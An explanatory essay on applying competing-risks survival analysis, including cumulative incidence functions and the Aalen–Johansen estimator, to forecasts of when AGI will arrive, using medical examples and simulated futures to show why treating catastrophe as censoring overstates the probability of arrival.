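# Cumulative incidence functions versus naive survival curves for AGI arrival forecasts

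## Forecasting a date when another event can come first

A forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, is usually a curve that gives the probability that AGI will exist by each future year. Forecasters get these curves from expert surveys, prediction markets, models of computing power and written scenarios, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews. At the time of that review, in early 2026, the central estimates from markets and computing models were in the 2030s, and the latest large expert survey had a median of 2047.

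Anyone drawing an AGI arrival curve has to account for events that would permanently prevent AGI if they came first, such as human extinction or a collapse of civilization from which people never recover. Statisticians call these competing events. Medical researchers have long had the same problem, since patients can die before the disease under study comes back. They usually use the cumulative incidence function, which is the probability that the event of interest happens by a given time with no competing event before it. The naive alternative is to treat competing events as missing data and subtract an ordinary survival curve from one, which overstates the chance of arrival.

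Suppose a forecaster expects AGI around the middle of the century but also sees a real chance of extinction or lasting collapse before then. If someone asks her for the probability of AGI by 2060, she could answer for the world as she expects it to go, catastrophes included, or for a world in which research continues undisturbed. Both probabilities are useful, but the one for the undisturbed world is higher, and readers can't tell which she means if she says only "70 percent by 2060."

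Asking a forecaster when she expects AGI can also mislead. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026) notes that if she gives any probability to AGI never arriving, her average arrival date is infinite or undefined, because a future without AGI has no arrival date to average. It guesses that most people who quote a timeline mean the median, the date by which AGI becomes more likely than not to have arrived.

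### Hazard, survival and censoring

The vocabulary comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things take to happen. The time to event is the time between a case's starting point and the event. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) uses the example of 100 breast cancer patients who have had surgery, with death as the event. Five die at the end of the first year and ten more at the end of the second.

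The hazard is the rate at which the event happens among those to whom it has not happened yet. In the first year, 5 of the 100 patients die, so the hazard is 5 percent. In the second, 10 of the remaining 95 die, so it is about 10.5 percent. The survival curve shows the share still alive, which is 95 percent after one year. About 89.5 percent of those patients survive the second year, so the curve falls to 95 percent times 89.5 percent, or 85 percent. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method of drawing a survival curve from patient data, is based on this kind of multiplication. One minus the curve is the chance of having died by a given time. After two years it is 15 percent, which matches the 15 deaths among the 100 patients.

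In continuous time, the hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability that the event has happened is 1 − e^(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, applies this formula to an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11 percent. The probability is below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the event has not yet happened. The gap is much wider at larger hazards, and a cumulative hazard of 1.386 gives a probability of 75 percent.

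AGI forecasters already work with hazards. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) starts from the chance that someone builds AGI in the next year, given that nobody has so far. Its simplest version uses Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Under that rule, after 64 years without success since the field began in 1956, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 66, and it shrinks slightly with each further year of failure. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure together gives about 0.8 by 2036, so the probability of AGI by then is about 20 percent. Davidson thought this figure was too high (his own central estimate was 8 percent), but the calculation follows the same steps as the cancer example. It allows for only one kind of event, the arrival of AGI.

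In real studies, unlike the example of the hundred patients, researchers stop observing some people before learning their outcome. Suppose the event is now relapse, the return of the cancer. One patient moves abroad after eighteen months and loses contact. Another is well on the day the study closes. Neither is known to have relapsed, but either still could. Statisticians call these cases censored. With the Kaplan–Meier method, the analyst counts censored patients among those at risk until observation ends, then drops them. This works if the people who leave go on to relapse at the same rate as the people who stay.

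A third patient dies in a traffic accident. She has also left the study without a relapse, but unlike the patient who moved away, she can no longer relapse.

This difference is easy to lose in a spreadsheet. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* lists the broad reasons why a patient might not have the event during a study. The standard Kaplan–Meier method labels patients who have a competing event "censored", the same label it gives to those who are lost to follow-up or reach the end of the study. Satagopan and colleagues give two examples from a registry of 755 people with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease in which some patients develop blood cancer. Patient 746 was alive and had no blood cancer when follow-up ended at 509 months. Patient 747 died at 522 months, also without having developed it. A Kaplan–Meier analysis codes both as censored. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty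 data* explains why this is a problem in studies of artificial hips. The method assumes that censored patients have the same risk of a repeat operation as everyone else, but patients who have died can't have one.

Whether death counts as censoring depends on the question. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* defines a censoring event as one that leaves the outcome of interest unknown. If a doctor wants to know how many of her patients will relapse, she can count a patient who dies first as not relapsing. But if she wants to know how many would relapse if nobody died of anything else first, death is censoring, because she can't know whether that patient would have relapsed. She then has to assume that the patients who died would have relapsed at the same rate as the survivors, which she can't check. Columbia Public Health's *Competing Risk Analysis* gives the example of someone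 who dies of a heart attack, where nobody can find out whether that person would otherwise have died of breast cancer.

### From patients to histories

In the AGI case, each patient becomes one possible history of the world, starting today, and relapse becomes the arrival of AGI. The forecaster writes a simulation, runs it many times and stops every run at 2060. A run that reaches 2060 with researchers still at work and no AGI is censored, because AGI could arrive in 2061. A run in which everyone dies in 2045, before AGI arrives, is not censored, because the forecaster knows that AGI will never arrive in it. The event-free survival, S(t), is the share of histories in which neither AGI nor a competing event has happened by time t.

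| Simulated history | AGI by 2050? | AGI ever? | How to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in 2041 | Yes | Yes | Arrival, 2041 |
| The same history, but a war costs ten years | No | Yes | Arrival, 2051 |
| Extinction in 2045 | No | No | Competing event, 2045 |
| Neither event by 2060, when the run stops | No | Unknown | Censored, 2060 |

People are most likely to misclassify the row for the war, because the war is a disaster and, like extinction, keeps AGI from arriving by 2050. A forecast for 2050 alone can't distinguish the two. If the forecast extends to 2060, AGI arrives in the history with the war but never in the history with extinction. The war lowers the hazard rate of AGI arrival for a decade, whereas extinction sets it to zero permanently. A war that only delays AGI therefore belongs in the forecast as a later arrival, not as a competing event.

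Some events are harder to classify, such as the indefinite ban that *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* mentions as one reason AGI might never come. A ban is a competing event only if it lasts forever, and one that a later government could repeal is a delay of unknown length. Medical usage can be looser. Satagopan and colleagues count preventive removal of the ovaries as a competing event for ovarian cancer, although they describe the operation as only making the cancer much less likely. The strict definition seems better for AGI, because almost any setback makes AGI less likely for a while, and under the loose definition a bad recession might count as a competing event.

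The order of events also matters. Much of the worry about AI catastrophe concerns what AGI might do once it exists. A catastrophe caused by AGI can only happen after AGI arrives, so it does not reduce the probability that AGI arrives.

### One history and no cohort

A hospital can estimate a relapse curve from hundreds of patients. No one can estimate an AGI arrival curve this way, because it would require data on many civilizations, some of which built AGI while others died out. We have only one human history, and it is still going on.

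The methods apply to forecasters' simulated futures and stated beliefs. Davidson says his probabilities are "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances". Similarly, a forecaster's hazard for 2040 is the probability she assigns to AGI arriving that year, given that neither AGI nor a competing event has happened earlier. Each run of her simulation is a draw from what she already believes, so running more of them makes the arithmetic more precise but doesn't make her beliefs more accurate.

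The forecaster has two advantages over the doctor. She chooses when her simulated runs stop, so a cut-off at 2060 is unrelated to how close any run was to AGI. This automatically satisfies the assumption that keeps censoring from biasing the estimate. She can also rerun a history without the catastrophe to see when AGI would have arrived, which a doctor cannot do, although the result is only as reliable as her model.

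No published AGI forecast appears to have used Kaplan–Meier itself. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts produced the curve for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fitted a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The survey did not follow cases over time, so there was no censoring for Kaplan–Meier to handle.

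The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes closer to a cohort because it produces many simulated futures, which its forecasters then adjust by judgment. One forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 6 percent chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. He described this as a chance of things taking decades longer, so the figure is for slow progress and does not show how likely he thinks it is that AGI never arrives.

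The mistake enters AGI forecasting mainly when readers take a curve that leaves out catastrophe for a prediction. The omission is often deliberate and made for a decent reason. The survey in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) is a good example, though it is much older than that date suggests, since the years respondents could choose from began at 2012. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence", roughly a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Under that assumption, the median answer across all groups for a 50 percent chance was 2040.

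Respondents who thought such machines impossible could tick a box marked "never", but those who expected a nuclear war to end science first had no way to say so. Because the instruction rules out the ten-year war as well as extinction, it removes some delays along with the competing events. A journalist who reported the result as "experts see even odds by 2040" would omit the condition, and readers would be misled in much the same way as if a statistician had censored every catastrophe.

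Forecasters publish three quantities under the heading of AGI timelines:

- The cumulative incidence, F(t), is the probability that AGI actually arrives by time t, with no competing event before it.
- The no-disruption probability, which statisticians call the net probability, is the probability that AGI would arrive by time t in a world without competing events.
- The conditional date is when AGI arrives, given that it does arrive, and forecasters usually give it as a median year.

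The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports two of these side by side, from a panel polled in April and May of that year. The milestone was a commercially available system that outdoes 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. That is a cumulative incidence, since the published wording contained no instruction to set catastrophe aside. Conditional on the milestone being reached, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. The other 20 percent covers both AGI arriving after 2100 and AGI never arriving, which panelists were not asked to separate.

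## Why treating catastrophe as censoring overstates the chance of AGI

A forecaster who allows for catastrophe (here, any competing event) needs two hazards for every future year. The first, a(t), is the rate at which AGI arrives in histories where neither AGI nor catastrophe has happened yet. The second, c(t), is the rate at which catastrophe occurs in those same histories. Statisticians call these cause-specific hazards. They can rise or fall over time, according to her beliefs.

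She can calculate the probability of AGI by 2060 from these hazards in two ways. The first gives the cumulative incidence. The second treats catastrophe as censoring and gives a probability that is never lower and usually higher. Medical researchers often use the second method. *Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 50 recent studies from leading medical journals, all of patients prone to more than one serious illness. In 24 of them, the researchers treated a competing event as censoring when they drew a Kaplan–Meier curve.

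### Two curves from the same hazards

A history stays event-free only while it escapes both AGI and catastrophe, so the event-free survival falls with both hazards:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [a(u) + c(u)] du)

For AGI to arrive in a short interval du just after time u, nothing can have happened before u, which has probability S(u). AGI must then arrive within the interval, which has probability a(u)du. Multiplying the two and adding up over all times until t gives the cumulative incidence:

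F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ a(u) S(u) du

*Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (Espuny-Pujol, 2026) calls this the "real-world probability" of the event. The same formula with c(u) in place of a(u) gives the probability that catastrophe comes first. By time t, either AGI has come first, catastrophe has come first, or neither has happened, so the three probabilities sum to 100 percent.

Now suppose she treats catastrophe as censoring. She drops each ruined history at the moment of the catastrophe and carries on with the rest. Among the rest, AGI still arrives at the rate a(t), and c(t) no longer appears anywhere in the calculation. Her survival curve falls with a alone:

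S_A(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ a(u) du)

The naive probability of AGI is one minus this curve. To compare it with F(t), it helps to write it as a sum over time as well. The curve starts at 1 and falls at the rate a(u)S_A(u), so by time t it has fallen by

1 − S_A(t) = ∫₀ᵗ a(u) S_A(u) du

The two integrals differ only in the survival curve that multiplies a(u), and those two curves have a simple relationship:

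S(u) = S_A(u) × exp(−∫₀ᵘ c(v) dv)

The last factor equals 1 if there has been no risk of catastrophe up to time u, and is below 1 otherwise, so S_A is never below S. Since a(u) is never negative, the naive integral is never smaller than the cumulative incidence. The gap between them is ∫₀ᵗ a(u)[S_A(u) − S(u)]du, which never shrinks as the forecast horizon t grows, because the integrand is never negative. Espuny-Pujol proves the same result for the step-shaped curves estimated from data. The proof works whether or not AGI and catastrophe have common causes, because it uses only the two hazards.

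Both calculations use the correct hazard a(t). Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025), in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*, prove that an analyst who censors competing events gets the right cause-specific hazard. A history that ends in catastrophe leaves the at-risk group whether or not it is labelled "censored", so the label doesn't change the rate among the histories that remain. The mistake happens when the analyst converts the hazard into a probability as if AGI were the only event that could end a history.

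Rearranging the last equation shows that S_A(u) is S(u) multiplied by a number that grows with the accumulated risk of catastrophe. The analyst in effect gives every surviving history extra weight, to stand in for those that ended in catastrophe. This treats the lost histories as if AGI could still arrive in them at the same rate as in the survivors. Such weighting is sensible for the patient who moved abroad, but AGI can't arrive in a history where everyone has died.

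### Hazards of 4 percent and 1 percent

Suppose the hazard is a constant 4 percent a year for AGI and 1 percent a year for catastrophe. These numbers make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates. With constant hazards the integral has a simple solution, which Unkel, Amiri and colleagues (2018), in *On estimands and the analysis of adverse events*, give for the side effects of drugs:

F(t) = a/(a + c) × (1 − e^(−(a + c)t))

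The part in brackets is the probability that either AGI or catastrophe has happened by time t. The fraction in front is the probability that AGI comes first, here 4 in 5. After 25 years the cumulative incidence of AGI is 0.8 × (1 − e^(−1.25)), or 57.1 percent. The naive figure is 1 − e^(−1), or 63.2 percent.

| | 25 years | 75 years | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive probability of AGI | 63.2% | 95.0% | 100% |
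| Cumulative incidence of AGI | 57.1% | 78.1% | 80% |
| Catastrophe first | 14.3% | 19.5% | 20% |
| Neither yet | 28.7% | 2.4% | 0% |

The extra 6 points come from counting some catastrophes as AGI arrivals. In 10,000 histories that follow these hazards exactly, after 25 years AGI has arrived in 5,708, catastrophe has come first in 1,427, and neither has happened in 2,865. The naive calculation has no category for catastrophe, so it counts 6,321 histories as AGI arrivals and 3,679 as still waiting. This adds 613 of the catastrophes to the AGI arrivals and treats the other 814 as still waiting for AGI, although nobody is left in them to build it. At year 25, the calculation is in effect counting each history that is really still waiting as 1.28 histories, and by year 75 as 2.12.

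The error is clearest in the long-run limit. The naive curve in this example rises to 100 percent, which a cumulative incidence curve doesn't have to do. *Bayesian survival analysis with BUGS* (2020) explains that a cumulative incidence curve levels off at the probability that its event is the one that happens. Unkel and colleagues object that anyone who uses the naive curve for side effects implicitly assumes that every patient eventually has the side effect, "possibly after death". For AGI, the equivalent assumption is that AGI eventually arrives in every history, including those in which humanity is extinct.

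Treating catastrophe as censoring also makes the forecast dates too early. AGI becomes more likely than not after 17.3 years on the naive curve, but after 19.6 years on the correct cumulative incidence curve. The gap is larger at higher thresholds. The naive curve reaches 90 percent after about 58 years, while the cumulative incidence curve never reaches it.

*Competing Risks* (Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett, 2025) proves that the overstatement, as a share of the no-disruption probability, equals the share of histories in which catastrophe comes first, among all those in which AGI would have arrived by time t without catastrophe. In the example, catastrophe comes first in 613 of 6,321 such histories after 25 years, or 9.7 percent. After 75 years, the share is 17.8 percent.

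The 9.7 percent is lower than the 14.3 percent chance that catastrophe comes first, since many of the histories in which it does would not have had AGI within 25 years anyway. Multiplying the naive forecast by the chance of avoiding catastrophe overcorrects. With a 1 percent hazard, the chance of getting through 25 years without a catastrophe, if nothing else could happen first, is 77.9 percent, and 63.2 percent times 77.9 percent is 49.2 percent. This excludes histories in which AGI arrives in year 10 and a catastrophe would have followed in year 20, which should count because AGI does arrive in them. A correct adjustment has to account for which event comes first, as the integral for F(t) does.

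### A sum above 100 percent

A forecaster can catch the mistake without knowing the correct answer by repeating the naive calculation with the roles reversed, treating AGI as censoring to get a probability of catastrophe. At 75 years this gives 1 − e^(−0.75), or 52.8 percent, while the naive probability of AGI is 95.0 percent. The two sum to 148 percent, which is impossible because only one of the events can come first.

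This version of the check only works at long horizons. After 25 years the two naive probabilities are 63.2 and 22.1 percent, and their sum of about 85 percent doesn't reveal the error. With these hazards the sum doesn't pass 100 percent until about year 32. A better check adds the probability that neither event has happened. The total should then be exactly 100 percent, but at 25 years it is 114 percent.

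The 14-point excess is the product of the two naive probabilities, 63.2 percent and 22.1 percent. If AGI and catastrophe were independent and neither could prevent the other, this would be the chance of both happening within 25 years. The naive method counts each such history twice, once under AGI and once under catastrophe. Espuny-Pujol uses the excess as a diagnostic, which analysts can compute from three ordinary survival curves. For two kinds of event, it is S − S_A − S_C + 1, where S_C is the survival curve that falls with c alone. He also proves that the excess is above zero by the end of follow-up in any dataset where at least two kinds of event occur.

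In real data, naive probabilities can add up to far more than 100 percent. Beuscart, Pagniez and colleagues (2012), in *Overestimation of the probability of death on peritoneal dialysis*, followed 383 kidney patients who could leave that treatment by dying, switching to another kind of dialysis or getting a transplant. The naive five-year probabilities were 50 percent for death, 59 percent for switching and 39 percent for a transplant. Adding the estimated 12 percent of patients still alive on the original treatment gives 160 percent. The competing-risks method gave 30, 32, 26 and 12 percent, which sum to 100.

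### What the naive curve measures

If AGI and catastrophe are independent, the naive curve equals the no-disruption probability, which is the chance of AGI by a given date if catastrophe were eliminated. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes this kind of risk from the risk "without elimination of competing events", which for AGI is the cumulative incidence. Under independence, the 63.2 percent is a correct forecast for a world without catastrophe, but it overstates the chance of AGI in the actual world, where catastrophe can happen first.

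Independence here means that knowing when a catastrophe would strike does not help predict when AGI would otherwise arrive. *Gaussian process regression for survival data with competing risks* (2013) works through the mathematics with and without this condition. When the risks are independent, exp(−∫a) is the survival curve in a world without the other risks. When they are dependent, removing the other risks changes which cases survive and therefore changes the hazard, so the original a(t) no longer applies.

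Beuscart and colleagues measured the naive curve's error by simulating two dialysis centers whose patients had identical survival times. Only the second center offered transplants, and as in real life, younger and healthier patients were more likely to get one. If the naive curve measured deaths in a world without transplants, it would have been the same for both centers. It was higher for the second, and the difference at ten years grew from 1.5 to 18 percentage points as the share of patients on the waiting list rose from 5 to 50 percent. Transplants had removed the patients with the longest to live, and the Kaplan–Meier method treated them as if they would have died at the same rate as the sicker patients who stayed.

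The naive curve can err in either direction as an estimate of when AGI would arrive in a world without catastrophe. If catastrophes mostly strike histories in which AI research is moving fast, for instance because rival countries go to war over it, the surviving histories would be the slow ones, and the curve would understate how soon AGI would arrive. If catastrophes mostly strike histories in which science is already in decline, the curve would overstate it. In both cases the curve would still be at or above the cumulative incidence, because the earlier proof does not assume that the timing of AGI is independent of the timing of catastrophe.

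Without assuming independence, the forecaster can only put limits on the no-disruption probability. *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom, 2025) starts from limits that Peterson derived in 1976. The no-disruption probability is at least the cumulative incidence and at most the probability that either event has happened. In the example, the range at 25 years is 57.1 to 71.3 percent. The lower limit holds if AGI would have arrived by then in none of the 1,427 ruined histories, and the upper limit holds if it would have arrived in all of them. The naive figure of 63.2 percent comes from assuming that it would have arrived in 613.

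Willems and colleagues note that these limits are the tightest possible from the observed data alone. They are also the tightest possible for a forecaster who knows only the two hazards. To narrow the range, she needs a further belief about how AI research would have gone in the histories that ended in catastrophe.

She also has to decide how the imaginary world avoids catastrophe. Koller and colleagues recount an example about a world without deaths from lung cancer. If a new chemotherapy had eliminated those deaths, deaths from other causes would be unaffected. If people had stopped smoking, deaths from heart disease would also fall, and the survival curve would look quite different. Similarly, better vaccines could prevent an extinction-level pandemic without much effect on AI research, but a world government strong enough to prevent every major war might also slow the research down. Worlds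 without catastrophe could therefore have different AGI arrival curves, depending on what prevented it.

### When the two curves agree

The gap between the naive curve and the cumulative incidence grows only when AGI could still arrive after some risk of catastrophe has accumulated. If there is no risk of catastrophe before 2050, the two are identical until then and separate afterward only if AGI could still arrive. The size of the gap can therefore depend as much on the timing of catastrophes as on their number.

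A catastrophe caused by a weaker AI system before AGI arrives adds to the overstatement, but one caused by AGI itself does not.

The curves are also close over short periods. The gap in the example is then roughly a × c × t²/2, so it grows with the square of the horizon. After five years the naive figure is 18.1 percent and the cumulative incidence is 17.7 percent. After ten years they are 33.0 and 31.5 percent. Someone forecasting AGI within the next few years could use the naive curve with little error, unless she thought the hazard of catastrophe was much higher than 1 percent a year.

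The naive catastrophe curve can be wrong even when the naive AGI curve is right. Suppose catastrophe is possible only after the last date at which AGI could arrive. The naive probability of AGI is then correct, but the naive probability that catastrophe comes first is too high, because it includes catastrophes that may well happen, but only after AGI has arrived.

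## The Aalen–Johansen estimator, worked on simulated futures

A forecaster who has written a simulation usually has no formula for the two hazards. She has a list of histories, each marked with the year in which AGI arrived, catastrophe struck or the run stopped. The Aalen–Johansen estimator turns such a list into a cumulative incidence curve, and it works whether the hazards are constant, rising or falling. It replaces the integral for F(t) with a sum:

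F(t) = Σ S(just before tᵢ) × (AGI arrivals at tᵢ ÷ histories still at risk at tᵢ)

The sum covers every year tᵢ up to t in which AGI arrives in at least one history. A history is at risk until AGI arrives, a catastrophe occurs, or its run stops. The event-free survival S starts at 100 percent, and each AGI arrival or catastrophe lowers it by the fraction of at-risk histories that the event ends. Catastrophes add nothing to F, but by lowering S they limit what later AGI arrivals can add.

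The estimator gets its name from two 1978 papers. *Nonparametric Estimation of Partial Transition Probabilities in Multiple Decrement Models* (Aalen, 1978) covers the competing-risks case, in which everyone starts in one state and can leave it in several ways. *An Empirical Transition Matrix for Non-homogeneous Markov Chains Based on Censored Observations* (Aalen and Johansen, 1978) extends the method to any finite number of states and allows movement back and forth between them, so a forecaster can include a collapse from which civilization recovers.

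A forecaster doesn't always need the Aalen–Johansen estimator. Without censoring, it reduces to simple tabulation (Therneau, Crowson and Atkinson, *Multi-state models and competing risks*, 2024). METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) plots 40 simulated futures, most of which reach 99 percent automation of AI research and development by the early-to-mid 2030s. With 40 complete runs like these, she can count how many have reached the milestone by each year and divide by 40. She needs the estimator when some runs stop before the date she is interested in.

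### Ten futures, line by line

Suppose a forecaster runs a 50-year simulation ten times. AGI arrives in four runs, in years 5, 15, 25 and 35. Catastrophe comes first in three others, in years 8, 12 and 30. One run stops in year 20, before either event happens, because the computer fails. The last two reach year 50 without either event.

| Year | What happens | At risk | Event-free just before | AGI so far | Catastrophe so far | Naive AGI so far |
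|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | AGI | 10 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 8 | Catastrophe | 9 | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10.0% |
| 12 | Catastrophe | 8 | 80% | 10% | 20% | 10.0% |
| 15 | AGI | 7 | 70% | 20% | 20% | 22.9% |
| 20 | Run stops | 6 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 22.9% |
| 25 | AGI | 5 | 60% | 32% | 20% | 38.3% |
| 30 | Catastrophe | 4 | 48% | 32% | 32% | 38.3% |
| 35 | AGI | 3 | 36% | 44% | 32% | 58.9% |
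| 50 | Two runs end | 2 | 24% | 44% | 32% | 58.9% |

In year 5, AGI arrives in one of the ten histories. Event-free survival just before is 100 percent, so the arrival adds 100 × 1/10, or 10 points, to the cumulative incidence of AGI, and event-free survival falls to 90 percent. In year 8, catastrophe ends one of the nine remaining histories, which adds 90 × 1/9, or 10 points, to the cumulative incidence of catastrophe. The next two events also add 10 points each. After the stopped history drops out, only five remain at risk, but event-free survival is still 60 percent, because neither AGI nor catastrophe had occurred in that history when it stopped. The AGI arrival in year 25 therefore adds 60 × 1/5, or 12 points. The catastrophe in year 30 and the AGI arrival in year 35 also add 12 points each.

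By year 50 the estimator gives 44 percent for AGI, 32 percent for catastrophe first and 24 percent for neither. These sum to 100 percent because, as Therneau and colleagues point out, every subject (here a simulated future) must be in some state.

The naive calculation uses the same at-risk counts but multiplies only the chances of avoiding AGI. These are 9/10, 6/7, 4/5 and 2/3, and their product is 41.1 percent, so the naive probability of AGI is 58.9 percent. Doing the same for catastrophe gives 8/9 × 7/8 × 3/4, or 58.3 percent, and a naive probability of 41.7 percent. The two naive probabilities sum to slightly more than 100 percent, even though neither event has happened in two of the histories.

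We can check this estimate with the constant-hazard formula from the previous section. The ten runs total 250 event-free years, with four AGI arrivals and three catastrophes, so the average hazards are 1.6 and 1.2 percent a year. With these hazards, the formula gives a 43.1 percent chance of AGI by year 50, close to the estimator's 44 percent. The two figures could have differed more if the hazards had changed a lot over the 50 years.

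Simulations that advance one year at a time can also produce ties, with AGI and catastrophe in the same year. Therneau and colleagues found similar ties in data on 1,384 people with a blood condition that can turn into cancer. Nine had cancer and death recorded in the same month, some because doctors found the cancer only at autopsy. The researchers counted the cancer as coming first, since it must have been there before the patient died. A forecaster should likewise have her simulation record which event came first within the year, especially if AGI caused the catastrophe.

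### The run that stopped in year 20

The stopped run is censored. It counts among the histories at risk for 20 years and then leaves the calculation, because AGI could still have arrived in it if the computer had kept working.

Two simpler ways of handling the run that stops at year 20 are wrong. If the forecaster counts it as a run without AGI, she gets 4 out of 10, or 40 percent, but this assumes AGI would not have arrived in the missing 30 years. If she deletes it, she gets 4 out of 9, or 44.4 percent, which happens to be close to the Aalen–Johansen estimate here. But deleting it discards the information that the run went 20 years with neither event. The probability of AGI by year 15 would then be 2 out of 9, or 22.2 percent, when it should be 20 percent, because all ten runs were observed up to then and AGI had arrived in two.

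The estimator in effect fills in the stopped run's missing years from the five histories still at risk after year 20. AGI arrives in two of those five by year 50, so it gives the stopped run a 2/5 chance of arrival by then. The final count would be five out of ten with that arrival and four without it, so the expected share is 2/5 × 50 percent + 3/5 × 40 percent = 44 percent.

A computer failure has nothing to do with how close a run was to AGI, so the other five runs are a fair guide. If she instead stopped runs by hand whenever chip production stalled, AGI would be less likely in the stopped run than in the ones she left going, and 44 percent would be too high. Aalen and Johansen allow censoring to depend "in almost arbitrary ways" on what has been observed in the past, but their model records only which state each history was in and when. It doesn't record chip production, so a stopping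 rule based on it can bias the estimate.

### Passing on shares of probability

Gooley, Leisenring, Crowley and Storer explained the difference between the two methods in *Estimation of Failure Probabilities in the Presence of Competing Risks* (1999) by describing how probability is redistributed among cases. Every case starts with an equal share of the total probability. When a case leaves observation with its outcome unknown, its share is divided equally among the cases still at risk. When the event of interest happens to a case, the case's whole share counts toward the probability of that event.

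Each of the ten simulated histories starts with 10 points. The Aalen–Johansen estimator redistributes points only from the stopped run, adding 2 to each of the five histories still at risk, for a new total of 12 each. The points of a history that ends in catastrophe stay with it and count toward the probability of catastrophe.

The naive calculation also redistributes the points of ruined histories. After the catastrophe in year 8, it adds 1.25 points to each of the eight remaining histories. The history ruined in year 12 has 11.25 points, including its share from the first, and dividing these among the seven histories left brings each to almost 12.9. By year 35 the three remaining histories have 20.6 points each, about twice their starting value.

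| AGI arrives in year | Points counted by Aalen–Johansen | Points counted by the naive method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 15 | 10 | 12.9 |
| 25 | 12 | 15.4 |
| 35 | 12 | 20.6 |
| Total | 44 | 58.9 |

Of the 32 points that belong to catastrophe, about 15 went to later AGI arrivals and about 17 to the two histories still open at year 50. More than half of the error in the AGI figure comes from the arrival in year 35, the only arrival after all three catastrophes.

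Weights can produce the same points as transfers. *Aalen-Johansen as an augmented IPCW estimator* (Mao, 2026) describes a method that averages over the cases whose state is known, weighting each by the inverse of its chance of staying uncensored that long. In year 20, one of the six at-risk runs stopped, so the estimated chance of staying uncensored past that year is 5/6. A run that continued past year 20 gets a weight of 6/5, which raises its 10 points to 12. Mao shows that this weighting gives exactly the same result as Aalen–Johansen if the histories at risk are all in the same state whenever censoring occurs, as they are here.

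### When a collapse is followed by recovery

So far every simulated catastrophe has been permanent. Suppose instead that the one in year 12 is a collapse, civilization recovers in year 22, and AGI arrives in year 40. The collapse only delays AGI, so the forecaster can't end the run at year 12 and record a catastrophe.

The general Aalen–Johansen estimator covers the whole sequence. It uses a table for each year in which any transition occurs. Each row is a starting state, and its entries give the share of histories in that state that move to each other state or stay where they are. Multiplying the tables in order up to a given date gives the probability of being in each state at that date. Therneau and colleagues give the medical equivalent, in which people can fall ill, recover and fall ill again, or die.

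The states are ongoing research, collapse, AGI and extinction. The sums up to year 12 are the same as before, except that the last 10 points go to collapse. The arrival in year 15 takes 10 points from ongoing research, leaving it with 60. When the run stops in year 20, five histories remain in ongoing research. In year 22 the collapsed history returns to ongoing research with its 10 points, so six histories share 70 points, or 11.7 each. AGI then arrives in years 25, 35 and 40, and extinction occurs in year 30.

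By year 50 the probability of AGI is 55 percent, of extinction 21.7 percent, and of ongoing research 23.3 percent. Reclassifying a single history raised the AGI figure by 11 points. The calculation also gives a 10 percent probability that civilization is collapsed at any given time between years 12 and 22.

Aalen and Johansen derived their estimator for a Markov process, in which the chance of the next step depends only on the current state and the date. Under that assumption, a rebuilt civilization would be as likely to reach AGI in a given year as one that never collapsed. That seems doubtful, since a rebuilt civilization might have lost its chip factories, or might have kept its libraries and be rushing to catch up.

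Mao explains that the estimated overall probability of each state at each date remains consistent (it approaches the right value as the number of histories grows) even when the Markov assumption fails, as long as censoring is independent of how the histories unfold. He proves that the estimator equals the weighted average described above plus a correction that uses the Markov model to predict where stopped cases would have ended up. For large samples the correction averages zero whether or not those predictions are right, so a bad Markov model makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them.

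This holds for the share of all histories that have reached AGI by a date, but not for every question about the tables. If a rebuilt civilization behaves differently from one that never collapsed, the tables may not give the right chance of AGI by year 50 for a civilization that collapsed in year 12. A forecaster who wants that chance could use only the runs with an early collapse, if she has enough of them.

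### The same events in a different order

The timing of catastrophes also affects the naive error. Suppose the arrival in year 25 and the catastrophe in year 30 of the ten futures trade places. The Aalen–Johansen estimate for AGI by year 50 stays at 44 percent, because each of the two events still adds 12 percentage points to its own cumulative incidence. The naive estimate rises from 58.9 to 61.4 percent, because the naive method redistributes the catastrophe's probability among later futures, which now include one more arrival.

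Espuny-Pujol shows how much the order of events can change the naive estimate, using 100 imaginary patients followed for six years. Thirty relapse, 40 die without relapsing and 30 have neither event. The correct probability of relapse is 30 percent whatever the order. If all the deaths come first, 60 patients are left when the relapses begin, so the naive method gives 30 out of 60, or 50 percent. If all the relapses come first, it gives 30 out of 100, which is correct.

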